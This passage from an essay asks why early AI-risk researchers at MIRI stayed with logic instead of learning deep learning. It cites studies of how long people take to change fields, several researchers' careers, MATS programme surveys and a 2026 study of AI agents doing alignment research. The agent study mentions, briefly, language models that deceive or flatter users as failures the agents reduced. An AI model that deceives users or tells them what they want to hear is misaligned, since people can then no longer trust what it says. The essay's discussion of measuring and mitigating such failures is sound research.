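| Same style as the last paper | 0.8–1.0 years | 0.8–1.2 years |
| First Soviet-style paper by someone who began in an American-style field | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| First American-style paper by someone who began in a Soviet-style field | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |

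These averages exaggerate how much moving delayed publication if the people who moved were slow to publish anyway. Borjas and Doran also compared papers within the same person's career, controlling for experience and the year. Before the influx, a first paper in the other style took about nine months longer. After the influx, it took a little over two years longer for people leaving Soviet-style fields, possibly because so many of them were trying to move at once.

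Even the nine months may not all have been spent learning. Some mathematicians may have run out of results in their old field and changed subject because of the long gap that followed. Borjas and Doran's data can't distinguish those gaps from time spent learning a new field. The average is also biased downward, because it leaves out people who, for example, spent three years trying to change fields and never published again.

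A logician taking up deep learning would have had to change more than most of these mathematicians, who still proved theorems after they moved. Their moves weren't trivial, though. The median distance between two fields was 0.99 on a citation scale where 0 is the same field and 1 is the field it cites least. MIRI's researchers could also study full-time, without a professor's teaching duties. Nine months is probably near the lower end of what a good logician would have needed to produce publishable experiments, and two years would not be surprising.

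The most productive mathematicians were the least likely to leave the crowded fields, although changing fields delayed them less than it did others. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians stayed because they gained most from working near talented newcomers. Something similar may have happened at MIRI, where the people best able to learn a new subject were also those whose work in logic was going well.

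### The price of a small change of direction

Biomedical scientists are also reluctant to change direction, even when offered funding to do so. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites scientists to apply for money set aside for research on a particular topic. He scored how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that rates two texts as similar when both often use the same rare terms. He then estimated how much extra money would make up for a topic being less familiar.

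A topic one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work required about four times as much expected grant money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the research, which put the extra amount at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The step is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An outsider would probably call both projects the same kind of work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity in the top percentile affected a scientist's decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as similarity at the 80th percentile.

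Part of the $1 million a year that Myers estimates for a step that small reflects laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. A logician could have run small neural network experiments for far less, so the figure may overstate the expense of moving from logic to deep learning. It also includes whatever else makes scientists reluctant to change, such as enjoying their present work. It therefore doesn't show whether a researcher is unable to do something new or doesn't want to, which is the distinction that matters for MIRI.

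Money was also a weaker motive at MIRI, which had looked for unusually committed people. A researcher who believes that human extinction is at stake may change fields more readily for that reason than for a grant, but may equally stay in logic if that seems the work most likely to prevent extinction.

Myers's study has one advantage over the evidence from mathematicians. He looked at scientists' decisions to apply, which they made before anyone knew how their projects would turn out, so his data include people whose change of direction later failed.

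### Four researchers who changed fields

Amodei was still a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics when he met Yudkowsky in October 2013. In late 2014 he joined the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, where Andrew Ng led the research. By December 2015 he had co-written *Deep Speech 2*, which described a neural network that transcribed English and Mandarin. He had taken about a year to get a job in machine learning and a little over two years to publish a major paper. He was better prepared than most logicians because he had trained as a physicist and worked with experimental data. When Wiblin interviewed him for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he was working on safety at OpenAI with Christiano.

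Christiano is the closest of the four to a MIRI logician. In 2013 MIRI credited him with the approach behind its new probabilistic logic. According to Filan (2021), he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from a given amount of data, so a student can earn a doctorate in it without training a large network. Yet in June 2017 he was the lead author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared short clips of a program's behaviour and the program learned from their choices. Leike, Legg and Amodei were among his co-authors. The paper came about four years after the logic, but he spent much of that time on his doctorate, so the retraining probably took much less than four years.

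Evans's change is harder to date. His doctorate was in philosophy, but he had learned some of the relevant mathematics and programming at MIT before he arrived in Oxford in 2015. He co-authored two reinforcement learning papers for workshops in December 2016, one to two years after he arrived, but was not the lead author of either.

Olah became a machine learning practitioner in three years at most, without a degree or any other formal qualification. In 2012, when he was working on software for 3D printing, he won a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for young people who pursue their own projects instead of going to university. By June 2015 he was an intern at Google and had helped write a widely read post about the strange pictures a neural network produces when a program exaggerates whatever the network detects. A year later he and Amodei led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

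All four learned alongside people who already trained models or wrote programs that learn from data. Amodei joined a speech recognition team, Olah went to Google, Evans had worked with a computing group at MIT, and Christiano's co-authors included experienced practitioners. Their careers suggest that a very able person could learn machine learning in one to three years with this kind of help. They are little evidence of how long a logician at MIRI in 2013 would have needed with only textbooks and online courses.

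People with a related background could learn machine learning much faster. Daniel Ziegler spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got a job there as a research engineer, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. But he had already begun a machine learning PhD at Stanford, and most people would need more than six weeks to learn the subject. Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain. William Saunders studied computer science, learned some machine learning during a master's degree and then spent a year and a half at Google improving his skills before he turned to AI safety.

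These careers are well known because they went well. A physicist who spent 2013 trying to train networks, failed and went back to physics would have left little record of the attempt. The typical learning time was therefore probably longer than the times above, and some people who tried presumably never became good at machine learning.

### How much the learning time matters

These learning times change the calculation for the logician who could produce a theorem every six months or, once trained, a machine learning result every ten months. The table shows the minimum value she would have to place on a machine learning result, relative to a theorem, for changing fields to be worthwhile.

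| Time to learn | Two-year post | Ten-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 27 months | Never pays | 2.2 |

The rates of work are invented, but the nine months come from Borjas and Doran's comparison within careers, and the 27 months are close to the full time the mathematicians in their study took to publish a first paper in the other style. The learning time alone can determine whether retraining is worthwhile on a two-year post, but it makes little difference over ten years. A logician who thought experiments were twice as valuable as theorems should retrain if it takes nine months, and would be close to indifferent even if it took more than two years.

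A long learning time could therefore reasonably explain why someone like Carey, who had a fixed term of one or two years, might have kept to familiar methods. It explains much less about Yudkowsky, who had been at the institute since 2000, or Soares, who joined in 2014 and was still working on its research in 2020. Either could have spent two years learning to train models and still had years left to use the skill.

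In 2014, however, MIRI's researchers could not be sure of having ten years. MIRI depended on donations, and a team of three that gave up research for a year would have had little to show its donors. Soares thought advanced AI was probably decades away, leaving plenty of time to retrain, but he did not rule out its arrival within five years. A researcher who takes that possibility seriously has a strong reason to use the skills she already has.

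MIRI could also have avoided much of the delay by hiring one practitioner to teach the others. By 2015 it had LaVictoire, and several of his colleagues had some exposure to machine learning. The agenda they wrote in 2016 was still mostly theory, even though by then they could have learned at least some of the skills they lacked from colleagues. Taylor did not blame the agenda's failure on trouble with training models.

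### Retraining programmes

The best-documented programme for new AI safety researchers is MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22 and pairs them with experienced mentors for a few months. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. When surveyed, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or in the control of AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

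That is a high success rate, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply. The true share would be about 36% if none of the alumni who didn't answer the survey were still doing such work, and about 90% if all of them were. Even at 36%, the first four rounds alone would have produced more researchers than the whole field probably had in 2015.

Many MATS participants already knew machine learning when they arrived, so the program is only partly a case of retraining. One respondent thought that staying in a job as a machine learning engineer would have made them a better engineer than MATS did. Another gained more machine learning skill from ARENA, a separate course, than from MATS. Many participants were also at the beginning of their careers and had little to give up. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of the 63 participants were still studying for a degree.

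Some participants stay on after the main programme to finish their projects. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a group of 36, of whom 75% published their results in some form, including blog posts and code, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. MATS had selected these people twice, first for the programme and then for the extension, so both figures are a better guide to what its strongest participants can do than to what an average mathematician could.

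In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS surveyed alumni again a year later and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped their careers, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, the most common answer, while 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Many of these people needed someone to vouch for them as well as the skills to do the work.

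MATS alumni had a very different attitude to money from Myers's biomedical scientists. MATS paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part for nothing. After hearing from alumni, it later cut the hourly rate from $40 to $30. Alumni probably understate the pay they would have needed, because the program worked out for them, and a student gives up less by changing fields than a professor with a laboratory. Still, this is the closest comparison to the early AI risk community, and it suggests that motivated people will accept a large loss of income to change fields if offered a place and a mentor.

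No such programme existed in 2013. A MIRI researcher could watch Hinton's online lectures, as Krueger did in late 2012, but had to move to a university group to get much further, as Krueger then did.

### Who enters the field now

MATS received applications from about 2,200 people for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, several times the number of people who worked on AI risk in 2015.

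The selection method is almost the reverse of MIRI's in 2012. For experimental projects, MATS used a language model to score applicants on research skills (R), technical skills (T) and soft skills (S), and combined the scores as

0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S.

Machine learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Machine learning therefore counted for 17.5% of the total and mathematics for 7%. MATS also multiplied R by 0.6 if an applicant's research experience was distant from the project.

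Suppose each score is out of 100. A logician gets 90 for research, 95 for mathematics, 50 for software, 10 for machine learning and 80 for soft skills. The research score falls to 54 because logic is distant from the project, and the total is about 53. A machine learning student with 70 for research, 60 for mathematics, 70 for software, 80 for machine learning and 70 for soft skills gets a total of about 71. The institute that wanted olympiad medallists in 2012 would probably have preferred the logician.

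The formula shows that someone who wants to run AI safety experiments now has to compete with many people who already know how to train models. Mathematicians can still apply through MATS's separate theory track. MATS applicants also do not represent the whole field, since established researchers at AI companies have no reason to apply.

Interviews in the early 2020s with eleven already established safety researchers show a similar pattern. All had studied a STEM subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of PhD programmes, and almost all the others had finished a doctorate or were working on one, often in machine learning. The interviewer did not choose them at random, and eleven people are too few for percentages to mean much.

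The necessary skill had also become easier to acquire by then. The advice from the interviews was to learn linear algebra, probability, calculus and basic programming, take a course in deep learning, and be able to train and debug a model. Researchers could adapt a published reinforcement learning algorithm instead of writing a whole one themselves. A logician in 2010 would have had to build much more from scratch. Cancer research had similarly become easier to learn once manufacturers sold standard equipment for handling DNA.

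### Experiments by AI agents

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

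A logician with agents like these would no longer have to spend a month finding out why her network had learned nothing. The agents could try different settings, look for faults in the data and run the experiment again. Her learning time might fall from a year or two to weeks, and she might produce experiments faster than she produces theorems. If theorists kept writing proofs because they lacked the skill to run experiments, those who think experiments are more useful will probably start running them now.

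But the agents had a measure for each of the ten failures, because someone had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy, for example, and how to tell whether a method had reduced it. MIRI's hardest problems in 2013 had no such measures. Nobody had a test for whether a system's goals would survive a large increase in its intelligence, and Yudkowsky doubted that any test on a weaker system could settle it. A researcher who agrees with him has little reason to run more experiments, however easy they become. Even a researcher who disagrees still has to choose a good measure, and without experience of how models go wrong, she may accept a result that a practitioner would distrust.

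A few people had already learned machine learning and could choose their style of research freely. In *AMA*, Christiano said in 2021 that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had generally expected to return to. He had run a team that trained language models, so a lack of skill was not the reason he went back to theory. But he had trained in theory, and he may have returned to it partly because he was better at it.

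John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist, left a start-up in 2018, and then worked on a theory of abstraction with a grant for AI safety research. While working as a data scientist, he had become interested in the nature of agency for its own sake, so his interests and beliefs seem to explain his move to theory better than his skills do.

In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus believed agent foundations research was important but chose to do experiments first. This person planned to work out how to take neural networks apart into understandable pieces, which they thought would make it possible to start agent foundations research properly, and then to start on alignment. At MIRI in 2013, somebody who also believed in the importance of agent foundations but had no experience of neural networks would probably have gone straight to the theory.

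All three chose a research style that suited their view of the problem, but they chose before the 2026 agents, and three people are too few to show a trend. The MATS surveys count jobs, publications and connections. They don't compare people's beliefs about AI with the methods they used, so they can't show whether research styles now match beliefs more closely than before.

A better test would follow theorists who expect the danger to come from deep learning but still write proofs. They are the people most likely to have been held back by a lack of machine learning skill. If they were, they should be among the first to have AI agents run their experiments.
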